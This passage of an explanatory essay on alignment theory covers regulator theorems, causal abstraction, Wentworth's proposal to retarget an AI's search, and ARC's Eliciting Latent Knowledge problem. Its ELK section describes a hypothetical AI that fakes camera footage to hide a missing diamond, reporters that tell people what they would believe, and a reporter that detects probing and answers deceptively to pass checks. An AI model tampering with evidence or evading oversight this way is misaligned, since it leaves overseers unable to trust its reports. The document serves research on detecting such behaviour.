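| Off | 20, 21 or 22 | Cold | 19 | On: 19, 20 or 21 |

The thermostat's new belief always includes everything the person would still consider possible. It is often vaguer, because a thermostat with two states can't retain the fact that the room is at exactly 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting and require only that a belief never exclude something the evidence leaves open.

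To prove this in general, take an agent state $x$ and any environment state $y$ in $\psi(x)$. The pair $(x, y)$ is in $R$, and the system can't leave $R$, so the next pair $(x', y')$ is also in $R$. Then $y'$ is in $\psi(x')$, as required. Since $R$ lies inside $G$, the agent's goal is satisfied in every state it considers possible.

The argument also works in reverse, from consistent beliefs to a regulating set, so saying that the thermostat has these beliefs is another way of saying that it regulates the room. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. If we had accepted any temperature from 18 to 23 degrees, the largest regulating set would give the same thermostat the belief "18 to 22" when the heater is on and "19 to 23" when it is off. They still maintain, citing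 Dennett, that the patterns that make such a description possible are real.

### A doorstop and a detective

A doorstop keeps a door open by staying where it is. It has one state and no sensors, so $\psi$ assigns it a single belief, that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in $R$. This belief stays true because the system can't leave $R$. If the surroundings are complicated, with draughts and people coming and going, the belief may be a complicated set of possibilities, but it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this kind of model trivial because the beliefs don't depend on the agent's state in any interesting way. A designer can make a doorstop without modelling the door, although Conant and Ashby thought their theorem left designers no alternative to building a model first.

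Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective. Suppose there are four suspects, and the detective can ask two yes-or-no questions before having to name the culprit. Well-chosen questions reduce the possibilities from four to two to one. Here $\psi$ describes what the detective has learned at each stage.

A lazy detective who always names the butler also meets the definition of a good regulator if we choose an $R$ that contains only cases in which the butler did it. His model is then the fixed belief that the butler is guilty. To exclude this detective, we have to require success from the same starting state whichever of the four is guilty. A detective who succeeds must then end up in a different state for each culprit, because the same name can't be right in two of the cases. So the range of circumstances in which an agent has to succeed helps determine whether its model is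 trivial, much as the choice of tasks determined what an agent's memory must contain.

Even a non-trivial model may have nothing to do with how the agent works. Suppose we add a lamp that shows the thermostat's last reading but isn't connected to the heater. We count the lamp as part of the agent and use the same loop of six states as the regulating set. When the heater is on and the lamp shows "cold", the belief map now assigns probability 1 to the room being at 19 degrees. The lamp has made the thermostat's beliefs more precise, but changing it has no effect on the heater.

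The belief map records which states occur together. A non-trivial map supports the correlation claim, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that editing the agent's state would have the right effect, or that the agent compares possible futures.

### Any model in any system

If observers can choose their descriptions freely, they may be able to find any model they like. Hilary Putnam made this objection in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Putnam's book publicly rejected the view that mental states are computational states, which he had done more than any other philosopher to establish. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his theorem that every ordinary open system goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs.

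A stone warming on a windowsill passes through three different physical states. On the ring, Agent C goes from cell 2 to cell 3 to cell 4. We can label the stone's first state "position 2", its second "position 3" and its third "position 4". Under these labels, the stone follows the same sequence as C's internal map. If C returned to a cell, we would give two of the stone's states the same label.

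The natural reply is that C would have acted differently if its goal had been different. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Putnam answered this too, arguing that with enough freedom to define physical states, we can map the whole structure of what would have happened. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that no physical change corresponds to intervening on the labels. If we change C's stored position to 5, C turns back, but we can't change anything on the stone to make it do the same.

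A 2025 result makes even this reply look too weak for neural networks. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* treat a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, they apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates the network's activations into new variables, and match some of these to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the value of one matched variable with its value from a run on a different input, translate back to activations and let the network finish. The intervention succeeds if the network's output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

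*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. In effect, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and pick new activations that make the remaining layers give the required answer.

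They also trained such maps. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible enough map, interventions succeeded 100 per cent of the time in untrained models with random weights.

### Limits on the mapping

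One reply is to limit how complex the mapping may be. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. The stone fails this test because its interpretation needs a separate entry for every moment, which makes it as long as the history it describes. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps did well only on a model that had largely learned the task, while more powerful maps did well from the start of training. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and some networks seem to store information in ways that a linear map can't capture.

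Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a rule that no competent English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter *are*"). A language model's activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the next verb towards the singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. The intervention works even though the model doesn't normally connect gender with number this way.

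Their other example is easier to mistake for a real discovery. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a map for Llama 3.1 8B that appeared to locate this step. Copying in "no carry" from another sum changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they erased the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before, so it hardly seemed to depend on them. This is good evidence that a successful edit needn't act on anything the network normally uses, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

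The other reply to Putnam required success under intervention, and these results show that this isn't enough either. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that an unrestricted map gives an observer perfect control of the network in the algorithm's terms, and they are even willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If we think a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces match because the child has a general idea of sameness, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too.

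The maps for the mango task failed a test of this kind. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, interventions mostly stopped working. The edits to Othello-GPT, by contrast, worked even on boards that could never occur in a game.

### A test for alignment arguments

Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need representational content. We can likewise ask whether an alignment argument needs a fact about content, or only facts about what happens when someone edits the system or its circumstances change.

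Facts about edits hold under both content deflation and instrumentalism. Content deflation leaves the causal structure unchanged, and instrumentalism still requires a useful description of a system to predict what an edit will do. Of the three views, only the correlation-only view implies that the right edits don't exist, and researchers can check whether they do in each system.

The edits have to meet the standards above, though. The mapping shouldn't do the computation attributed to the network, the edit should work on cases that weren't used to find it, and the network should normally rely on the part the edit changes. An argument may also need to know where to make the edit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under intervention doesn't determine where in the system each variable is.

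We can apply the test by trying to restate an argument without words like "represents", "believes" and "about". Suppose an argument requires Agent B to turn back when we change its counter from 3 to 5. B turns back whatever the counter means, so the argument doesn't require a fact about content.

The case is different if the argument needs the counter to be *wrong*. Suppose B sets out from cell 2 for cell 4 after a builder has bricked up the passage between 3 and 4. B walks into the wall, adds one to its counter anyway, and stops in cell 3 with the counter at 4. The counter is wrong if it represents B's position, but right if it represents where B would be if every move had worked. B's earlier behaviour doesn't favour either reading, because the two positions were always the same before the passage was blocked. For Egan, the choice depends on what we want to explain, as it did with the frog.

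Other facts about the system can sometimes narrow the choice of reading. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a larger system treats a response as an error and tends to correct it, we may have grounds to call the response a mistake. For example, if B had a bumper that reset the counter after every failed move, we would have good reason to say the counter should match B's position. We could test for this correction by blocking a passage and watching whether the counter resets. B has no bumper, so an argument that needs its counter to be mistaken depends on which reading the observer chose.

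## Retargeting an AI's search

We can use Agent B's goal variable without deciding what it is about. Suppose B set out from cell 2 for cell 4 and has reached cell 3. If we change its goal from 4 to 1, then $d = (1 - 3) \bmod 6 = 4$, so B turns back and walks to cell 1. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes making the same kind of edit to a powerful AI.

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever we want it to pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction).
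2. Find the AI's retargetable search.
3. Set the search's goal input to that concept.

Retargeting the search depends on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world form much the same concepts, so the AI will have a concept of our target. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the AI, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued might happen.

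Alignment researchers often separate choosing the right objective for a system (outer alignment) from getting the system to pursue it (inner alignment). Wentworth thinks retargeting would remove the inner problem completely, because we would write the objective in directly. The outer problem would remain, and a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, so he doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. He also expects we would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search is only partly formed, because the AI could otherwise be misaligned before we retarget it.

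The idea of retargeting the search is still current, and it is the last step of the alignment plan in Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025). But few people work on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole research agenda has between one and ten full-time researchers.

### What counts as general-purpose search

For Wentworth, a general-purpose search takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. It can avoid going through every possible plan by splitting the problem into subproblems and calling itself on each one. It can also *relax* the problem, which means dropping some constraints, solving the easier version and using the answer as a guide. In a maze, for example, if we ignore the walls, the straight-line distance to the exit suggests which turn to try first.

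Agent C could do this on the ring. Suppose its table marks the passage between 3 and 4 as shut, and it wants to get from 2 to 4. Its guide is the distance to the goal with every passage open. C searches with A*, a standard method that always extends the route with the lowest total of moves made and moves remaining, as estimated by the guide. Going up to 3 gives $1 + 1 = 2$ and going down to 1 gives $1 + 3 = 4$, so C tries 3 first and finds a dead end. It then extends the other route through 6 and 5 to 4, with the total staying at 4 at each step. The same guide works for any goal cell, because the goal is one of its inputs.

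Recursion also gives a reason to expect that the search takes its goal as an input. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that even a system trained for a single goal has to aim its search at different things if it breaks that goal into subproblems.

### What the proposal needs besides planning

The planning claim leaves open whether anyone could give a system a different goal. To make that possible, the system needs a separate place for its goal, a way to express the new goal in its own concepts, and shortcuts that still work for the new goal. We also need control of the *outermost call*, the search for ways to achieve the system's overall goal, as opposed to the searches that solve its subproblems.

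| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate place for the goal | Only until it copies its string of moves | Yes | Yes |
| Goals it can express | Six cells | Six cells | Six cells |
| Methods that work for a new goal | No, each goal needs its own strings | Yes, for any cell | Yes, for any cell |
| Control of the outermost call | There is only one goal | There is only one goal | There is only one goal |

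B does as well as C here, although B doesn't plan. C does better when the circumstances change along with the goal. If we shut a passage in C's table and also give C a new goal, C works out a new route, whereas B may walk into the wall.

A planner can fail to meet the conditions. For example, a programmer could write "cell 4" into every line of C's search instead of storing it in a variable. C would still predict and compare outcomes, but there would be no single place to change its target.

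The second condition fails if we want C to go to whichever cell the builder is standing in, because nothing in C tracks the builder. Planners much more capable than C can have the same problem. For instance, MuZero's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect reward, which might include our target.

For the third, suppose C speeds up its search with a stored list of each cell's distance from cell 4, and always explores the cell with the lowest listed distance next. We put C in cell 2 and change its goal to the neighboring cell 1. Cell 1 has the highest listed distance, so C explores 3, 4, 5 and 6 before it considers cell 1. On a ring of 600 cells, the same mistake could make it explore 598 other cells first. If it had to stop after 20, it would never find the goal.

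The fourth condition matters once C has subproblems. Suppose both passages into cell 4 are locked and the key is in cell 1. To get from 2 to 4, C calls its search twice, first with cell 1 as the goal and then with cell 4. If we change only the first goal, from 1 to 3, C walks to 3 and then turns back for the key, because its overall goal is still cell 4. If we fix the goal of every call at 4, C never fetches the key, so it can't get in. To redirect C, we have to change the overall goal and leave C free to choose its subgoals.

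### Search in the world

A system can also search without a model by trying things out. For example, an agent that can read the number of its current cell could walk up through the numbers until it reaches its goal, turning round if it hits a wall. On the open ring it takes three moves on average, compared with 1.8 for A, B and C. But when a builder bricks up a passage, this agent still reaches every goal, while A, B and C can't until somebody updates them.

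*E. coli* looks for food in much the same way. Evolution and gradient descent also improve real candidates by testing them, though not everyone calls them search.

The walking agent has a goal we can edit, so retargetability doesn't require a world model. But a planner can reject a bad outcome before it occurs, while the walking agent's mistakes actually happen, which matters if some of them are irreversible. The walking agent can also look only for goals it can recognise from its observations when it reaches them. A planner can aim for a state that its sensors wouldn't reveal, as long as its model includes that state. Wentworth's proposal relies on this second ability, because sensors don't measure "what the user intends".

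### Where the plans come from

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the AI systems we care about would work by retargetable search, because search is inefficient compared with rules of thumb and training selects strongly for efficiency. An AI that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then finding a good plan depends mostly on how it generates them. If we changed only how it compares plans, we might not get what we wanted. For example, if an AI drafts ten plans to raise a company's profits and we make it choose the one that is best for the staff, we would still get a plan designed to raise profits.

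Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be imagining brute-force search. An efficient search uses heuristics, and relaxation can generate these for each new goal. Many heuristics, like straight-line distance in a maze, depend on the environment but not on the goal. Another example, from *Searching for Search*, is that almost any plan for a long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

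Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a search for a fixed goal, and training would presumably fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the search is a subroutine, and another part of the AI chooses the problems it solves. Wentworth had roughly the second in mind. Shah asked what retargeting would replace in that design. If we could replace the part that chooses the problems with a fixed concept of human values without crippling the AI, why hadn't training already put a fixed concept of reward there? Wentworth answered that we would replace only the outermost call to the search and let the AI keep setting its own subproblems. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller role.

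Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about retargeting humans. Wentworth argued that humans have a retargetable search, citing jobs that a colleague had taken on over two years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He expected that with good enough tools we could edit an adult's brain to pursue a chosen target, although the edited person would be far more single-minded than a normal person. Shah expected that this wouldn't work.

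The list of jobs is good evidence for a search that accepts many goals, but weak evidence that anyone could edit the outermost call. People normally take on a job for reasons of their own, so the job is a subproblem, like the key in cell 1.

### Stockfish and pawns

Mark Xu made a related objection using the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If we wanted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible instead of winning, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably require a new learning process. Taken literally, Xu's goal of maximising the most pawns you ever have is trivial, because a player starts with all eight. Keeping as many as possible would be a better example.

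Xu also thought that specialised shortcuts tend to multiply a system's speed. Sorting ten items by shuffling them until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem, needs a few dozen comparisons. If shortcuts for particular goals make that much difference, an AI retargeted at human values could not compete with one still pursuing the goal it trained for.

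Wentworth accepted that most training tasks have such shortcuts, but replied that an AI that depended on them wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that general systems pose most of the risk. Xu pointed out that general intelligence can still be uneven. Humans can pursue almost any goal, but they are much better at seeking status than at making enormous cubes of iron. Another commenter thought a less efficient AI could still be good enough if we retargeted all the relevant AIs, so that none had an advantage. Each of them could be right about some systems, depending on how much of a system's skill serves only one goal, which nobody had measured.

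Wentworth includes *instrumentally convergent subgoals* among the heuristics that survive a change of goal. These are subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any goal. A retargeted AI would probably keep them, which makes it more important that the target is right.

### Does training favour an inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce inner search because it tends to favour simple solutions, and a program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation.

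*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarcer than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, say 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications each, to get the best result. Making the program shorter gains little, and any computation used to compare candidates can't be used for better heuristics.

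The essay allows for an exception in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Search needs little extra computation there, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour it. The Sokoban network fits this exception quite well, since memorised solutions would be of little use on its randomly generated levels. It is therefore evidence that gradient descent can produce planning, but not that it usually will.

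Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". The essay uses it for comparing candidates and choosing the best, while Wentworth includes any sufficiently general method of problem-solving. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations, fits only Wentworth's definition. It works on an enormous range of problems but calculates each solution directly, without comparing candidates. Agent B is similar on a small scale. If an AI could calculate good plans this way for arbitrary goals, we might be able to retarget it even though the planning claim would be false.

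*Searching for Search* adds reasons to doubt that transformers search within a single prediction. Their fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps a search can take. A layer also can't call itself, so a network that evaluates positions at several stages of a search has to learn a separate copy of the evaluation for each stage. But if researchers don't find a search, it may still be present in a form that their method can't detect. For example, the network might compare threats or constraints instead of complete plans.

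### Writing the target

We would have to find the AI's representation of our target as well as its search. Wentworth originally wrote of identifying the AI's concept for the target, but he expected that in practice we would have to write the target in the AI's own "concept-language". He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

Researchers can already make simple edits to concepts. For instance, a method called ROME can change a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth argues that such methods aren't robust, because the parts of the network they edit usually carry several unrelated meanings. A reliable translation also needs a precise account of the human concept, ideally a mathematical one. In *The Plan* (2025), he still considers how networks represent the structure of the world a wide-open question.

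The translation doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to hold everywhere. Let $U(x)$ be how good an outcome $x$ really is and $V(x)$ the score that the retargeted search gives it, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $x_V$ is the outcome with the highest score and $x_U$ is the best outcome, then

$$U(x_V) \ge V(x_V) - \epsilon \ge V(x_U) - \epsilon \ge U(x_U) - 2\epsilon.$$

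If every plan's score is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the search loses at most $2\epsilon$. But suppose it scores 999 of 1,000 plans to within one point and gives the last plan 100 points when it is worth nothing. If no other plan scores above 90, the search chooses the worthless one. A target that is right in 99.9 per cent of cases can be completely wrong in the case the search selects. An AI that can consider stranger plans is more likely to find such a case.

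### One number in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on editing a goal. The experiment used a network with 3.5 million parameters and no built-in planner, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

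About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of numbers, and Mini and colleagues found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They first replaced the contents of these 11 grids with those from another maze, and looked at the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. So the grids mostly carried the cheese's position, along with some other information.

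They then changed one number out of 32,768, setting a single entry in one grid to 5.5. This often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, and it ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for the moves on the direct path to it. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move figures, so if every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path without an error only about 1 per cent of the time, or about 3 per cent at 0.695.

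Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the activations, the network sought cheese less, but adding the same difference had no effect.

This is partial redirection, and it does not show that the network compares routes. A rule such as "go towards the largest number in this grid, unless the corner pulls harder" could produce similar results. It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal, since the network may have gone on seeking cheese and merely registered it in the wrong place. To retarget the network in Wentworth's sense, we would have to make it seek something other than cheese.

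*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes a better test of that. The project trained a small agent alternately to collect blue keys and purple keys, aiming to edit it to collect a colour it had never had to seek. The agent learned to switch quickly between the two trained colours when the reward changed, but switching still took retraining, and the post doesn't report a successful edit.

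*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tried Wentworth's idea on a five-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, so many tasks share the same subgoals. Probes on the agent's activations could predict what it would gather or make next, but probes given only the game state did about as well, because the sensible next step was usually obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't change what the agent pursued.

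Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as for killing cows or placing stone on water, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the retrained copy. After transplants for two goals, the agent mostly pursued both. However, each transplant required first training a copy on the new goal, so the method only worked for goals that someone knew how to reward. The author concluded that the agent had goal-specific reflexes that one could partly redirect, but found no long-range reasoning that contained a goal one could change.

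### Planners that work in text

Language-model agents are much easier to redirect. An agent asked for a trip to Rome writes a plan and carries it out, and if the request changes to Oslo, the plan changes too. The instruction has its own place in the input and can express anything people can put into words, and the agent can write its own subgoals under it. Each written step also becomes input for the next, so the whole plan isn't bound by the limit on steps within one prediction. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* suggests that such agents may already have learned about any goal we would want to give them.

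So in everyday use, these agents seem to meet most of the proposal's conditions without anyone inspecting their internals, but three things remain unsettled.

The instruction may not set the outermost call of the search, which pursues the agent's overall goal. Suppose Agent C's overall goal is to collect coins, and we give it a coin whenever it reaches the cell we name. It goes to 4 when we say 4 and to 6 when we say 6, so we seem to have full control. Then someone leaves a bag of coins in cell 1, and C goes there whatever we say. Until then, C behaves just like an agent whose overall goal is to obey. A language model could follow instructions because doing so serves another goal, because obeying is its overall goal, or out of habit, with no overall goal.

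The written plan may not determine the action. The model that played noughts and crosses described the wrong board and still picked the best move. Altering a step in the written plan would test whether the agent follows it. Even if it does, something other than the plan could determine the action in unusual situations, just as later layers in the chess network Leela overrode winning moves.

The model still has to interpret an instruction such as "Do what the user intends", and what the agent then does depends on how the model's concepts extend to cases its training didn't cover. Wentworth's translation problem therefore remains, although ordinary requests rarely expose it. Retargeting is meant for the case in which instructions stop working as models become more capable, and would be unnecessary otherwise.

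### What different kinds of steering need

| Method | What has to be true of the system |
|---|---|
| Giving an instruction | Its behaviour depends on the instruction in the right way |
| Retraining, or transplanting weights | It can learn the new goal from a reward we can supply |
| Adding a vector to its activations | The edit shifts its behaviour in a known direction |
| Editing a goal variable, as in Agent B | It keeps using that variable, and has a method that works for the new value |
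| Retargeting the search | It can work out plans for goals and circumstances it never trained on, and we can set its overall goal in its own concepts |

Only the last of these needs anything like the planning claim. Strictly, it needs a general problem-solver that has a model and takes a goal as input, whether or not the solver compares candidates. In a world as varied as ours, such a solver is probably a planner. The correlation claim is far too weak, because finding a concept of human values with a probe doesn't show that any search could use it. If the structured-model claim is true, we can edit the concept with predictable effects, but there may still be no search to retarget.

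The edits in the proposal's last step can still work under either content deflation or instrumentalism, because whether an edit redirects an AI doesn't depend on what anyone calls the part that changed. But on the correlation-only view, there is no search to retarget.

Finding the target is more delicate, because the proposal seems to need a state inside the AI that really represents what the user intends. Suppose we find a state that fits both "what the user intends" and "what the user will approve of", because the two have always coincided. If content deflation is right, there may be no further fact about which of them the state represents. But there is still a fact about what the AI would do after the edit in a situation where the two differ, and that is what we need to know. Labeling the state "user intention" doesn't tell us this, so we would have to test the edited system in such situations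 or understand its workings well enough to predict the result.

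## Eliciting what a model knows

Before anyone makes a state inside an AI the target of a search, they need to know whether that state corresponds to what the user intends or to what the user will approve of. The same ambiguity arises when people only want the AI to answer a question truthfully. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. ARC says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

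### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond guarded in a vault full of machinery that an AI controls. The AI's *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. If the AI's search picks actions that put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while someone removes the real one, the predictor seems to have information that people can't see in the footage.

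Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers from that. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

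### A thousand honest recordings and a fake

Suppose we have 1,000 recordings from a camera that nobody has tampered with. The diamond is there in 900 and gone in 100, and people label them all correctly. In one more recording, the diamond is gone, but a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it.

| "Is the diamond there?" | 900 recordings | 100 recordings | Recording with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
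| The truth | Yes | No | No |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person's label | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000 on the honest recordings. If we add the last recording with the label a person would give it, the human simulator matches all 1,001 labels and the direct translator only 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If we know about the screen and correct the label, the translator matches all 1,001 and the simulator only 1,000. But a reporter that detects this particular screen and otherwise simulates a person also scores 1,001, and it will give the wrong answer when a different trick fools the person.

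The correlation claim is too weak for the same reason. A probe that tracks whether the footage shows a diamond is right about the diamond itself in 1,000 of the 1,001 recordings, and wrong in the one where we needed it. That case won't stay rare, because the vault's search selects plans by how good their footage looks. If one plan in 1,001 guarantees perfect footage by putting up a screen, the search will choose it every time.

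Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie in several ways. For example, a person could plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows things that an onlooker would miss. But a reporter could simulate a very careful onlooker who checks for every trick that a person could think of. That reporter would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding, which a powerful AI might find.

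Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows and the model of people doesn't, so if the predictor is big enough, the simulator is simpler.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ways to elicit what a model knows, and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, with counterexamples. One idea was to reward a reporter if its answers vary between situations that look the same on camera, as a direct translator's would. A human simulator could get the same reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

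These counterexamples need only be possible. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so its failure to find one isn't evidence that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent.

### When the screen tears

Now suppose the screen will tear at noon. Until then, the camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one is there, but afterward it shows a diamond only if the real one is there. To predict the whole day's footage, the predictor has to track the diamond separately from its picture.

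We can use this to check a state that we think tracks the diamond. In the case with the screen, we edit the state from "gone" to "there". If we have the right state, the predicted morning footage stays the same and the predicted afternoon footage changes from an empty pedestal to a diamond. Editing a state that tracks how the morning footage looks would change the predicted morning footage. Editing a state that tracks what a viewer will believe shouldn't change any of the predicted footage, unless the viewer later does something on camera. Probes for all three states could score equally well on the honest recordings, but the edits have different effects.

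So elicitation needs a state that the predictions depend on and that we can tell apart from its correlates. This is the structured-model claim, restricted to the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues use a similar informal standard, on which a model knows a fact if part of its computation is reliably correlated with the fact and that correlation helps explain the model's success.

If the screen never tears, and nothing else the predictor has to predict depends on the diamond, the predictor can stop tracking the diamond without making any mistakes. There may then be no latent knowledge for a reporter to elicit.

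We also have to use the footage to judge whether an edit worked. Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal was to change the predictor's state as little as possible until the reporter gave a different answer, let the predictor continue from there, and see whether the reporter's other answers made sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors part of the predictor's state for signs of such editing. When it finds them, it treats the edit as a coded instruction and answers as a person would expect, so it passes every check on its answers. A check on the afternoon footage would be harder to pass this way, because the coded change needn't make a diamond appear there. But that check works only for facts that affect predictions we can verify.

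Elicitation doesn't need the planning claim. The predictor only forecasts, and it would have the same information about the screen if a person had chosen the actions. The search makes tampering more likely, but the reporter doesn't use the search.

### Answers with no place of their own

A predictor may have no variable for "the diamond is on the pedestal". Christiano and colleagues give the example of one that tracks what is at each point in space. A direct translator could check whether any of the points on the pedestal contain diamond. We would have to change many variables at once to edit the answer, but the predictions do depend on those variables and the translation is simple.

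The planned actions and earlier footage in the predictor's input may together determine where the diamond will end up, and the predictions depend on them. But a reporter that got the answer from the input would have to compute what the vault's machinery will do. The predictor is useful only if it has already done most of that computation. There is no sharp line between reading an answer and computing it, and powerful probes raise the same problem.

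The predictor might also compute the answer only when someone asks. Suppose it can forecast the view from a front camera or a side camera, and works out what is behind the screen only for the side view. While it forecasts the front view, no internal state tracks the diamond, so a probe would find nothing. We would have to ask for the side view and then read the internal state. The side view alone wouldn't show whether the diamond is there, because a cleverer plan could fake that view too.

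A model could also store the answer in a different place each time. *ELK prize results* describes a predictor that stores a list of claims about the world in an internal language, in the order it encounters them. The claim about the diamond might be fifth on one list and ninetieth on another. A probe that always reads the same activations would miss it, even though every forecast used it. The structured-model claim can still be true of such a predictor, but we would have to learn how the list works before we could find and edit the right entry.

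### Can an agent's choices reveal what it knows?

Richens and colleagues suggest an approach that does not require inspecting the agent's internals. They cite ARC's report on the difficulty of supervising an agent that knows more than its supervisor, and say their theorem points towards a solution.

Suppose a plan actually keeps the diamond in the vault one time in ten, but the camera shows it there every time. We offer an agent the usual choice. It can turn left and then have the diamond stay at most $k$ times in ten, or turn right and then have it stay more than $k$ times. If the agent pursues the real diamond, it turns right when $k$ is 0 and left from $k = 1$, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1. If training taught it to treat "the diamond stays" as "the camera shows the diamond", it turns right until $k$ reaches 10, which gives an estimate of 1.

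The theorem covers only agents that succeed at goals about the real diamond, and to check that an agent does, we would already need to know where the diamond is. So we can't tell whether an agent succeeds at goals about the diamond or only at goals about the footage, just as we couldn't tell the two reporters apart. Using goals that refer only to the footage doesn't help either because, as Cifuentes argued, an agent can be optimal for them without knowing about anything it can't observe.

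Unfamiliar concepts cause a separate problem. The person asking has to build the goals from states they can name, and the recovered model contains only those states. Imagine that the AI has discovered a fault in the vault's electronics for which people have no concept. A certain action keeps the diamond safe 99 per cent of the time without the fault and never with it, and the fault is present one time in a hundred. If our word for both conditions is "normal", the most we can hope to recover is that the action works about 98 per cent of the time when the vault is normal. That is a correct average, but it doesn't tell us that the fault is present today. (Strictly, the theorem no longer applies, because our states leave out something that affects what happens next.)

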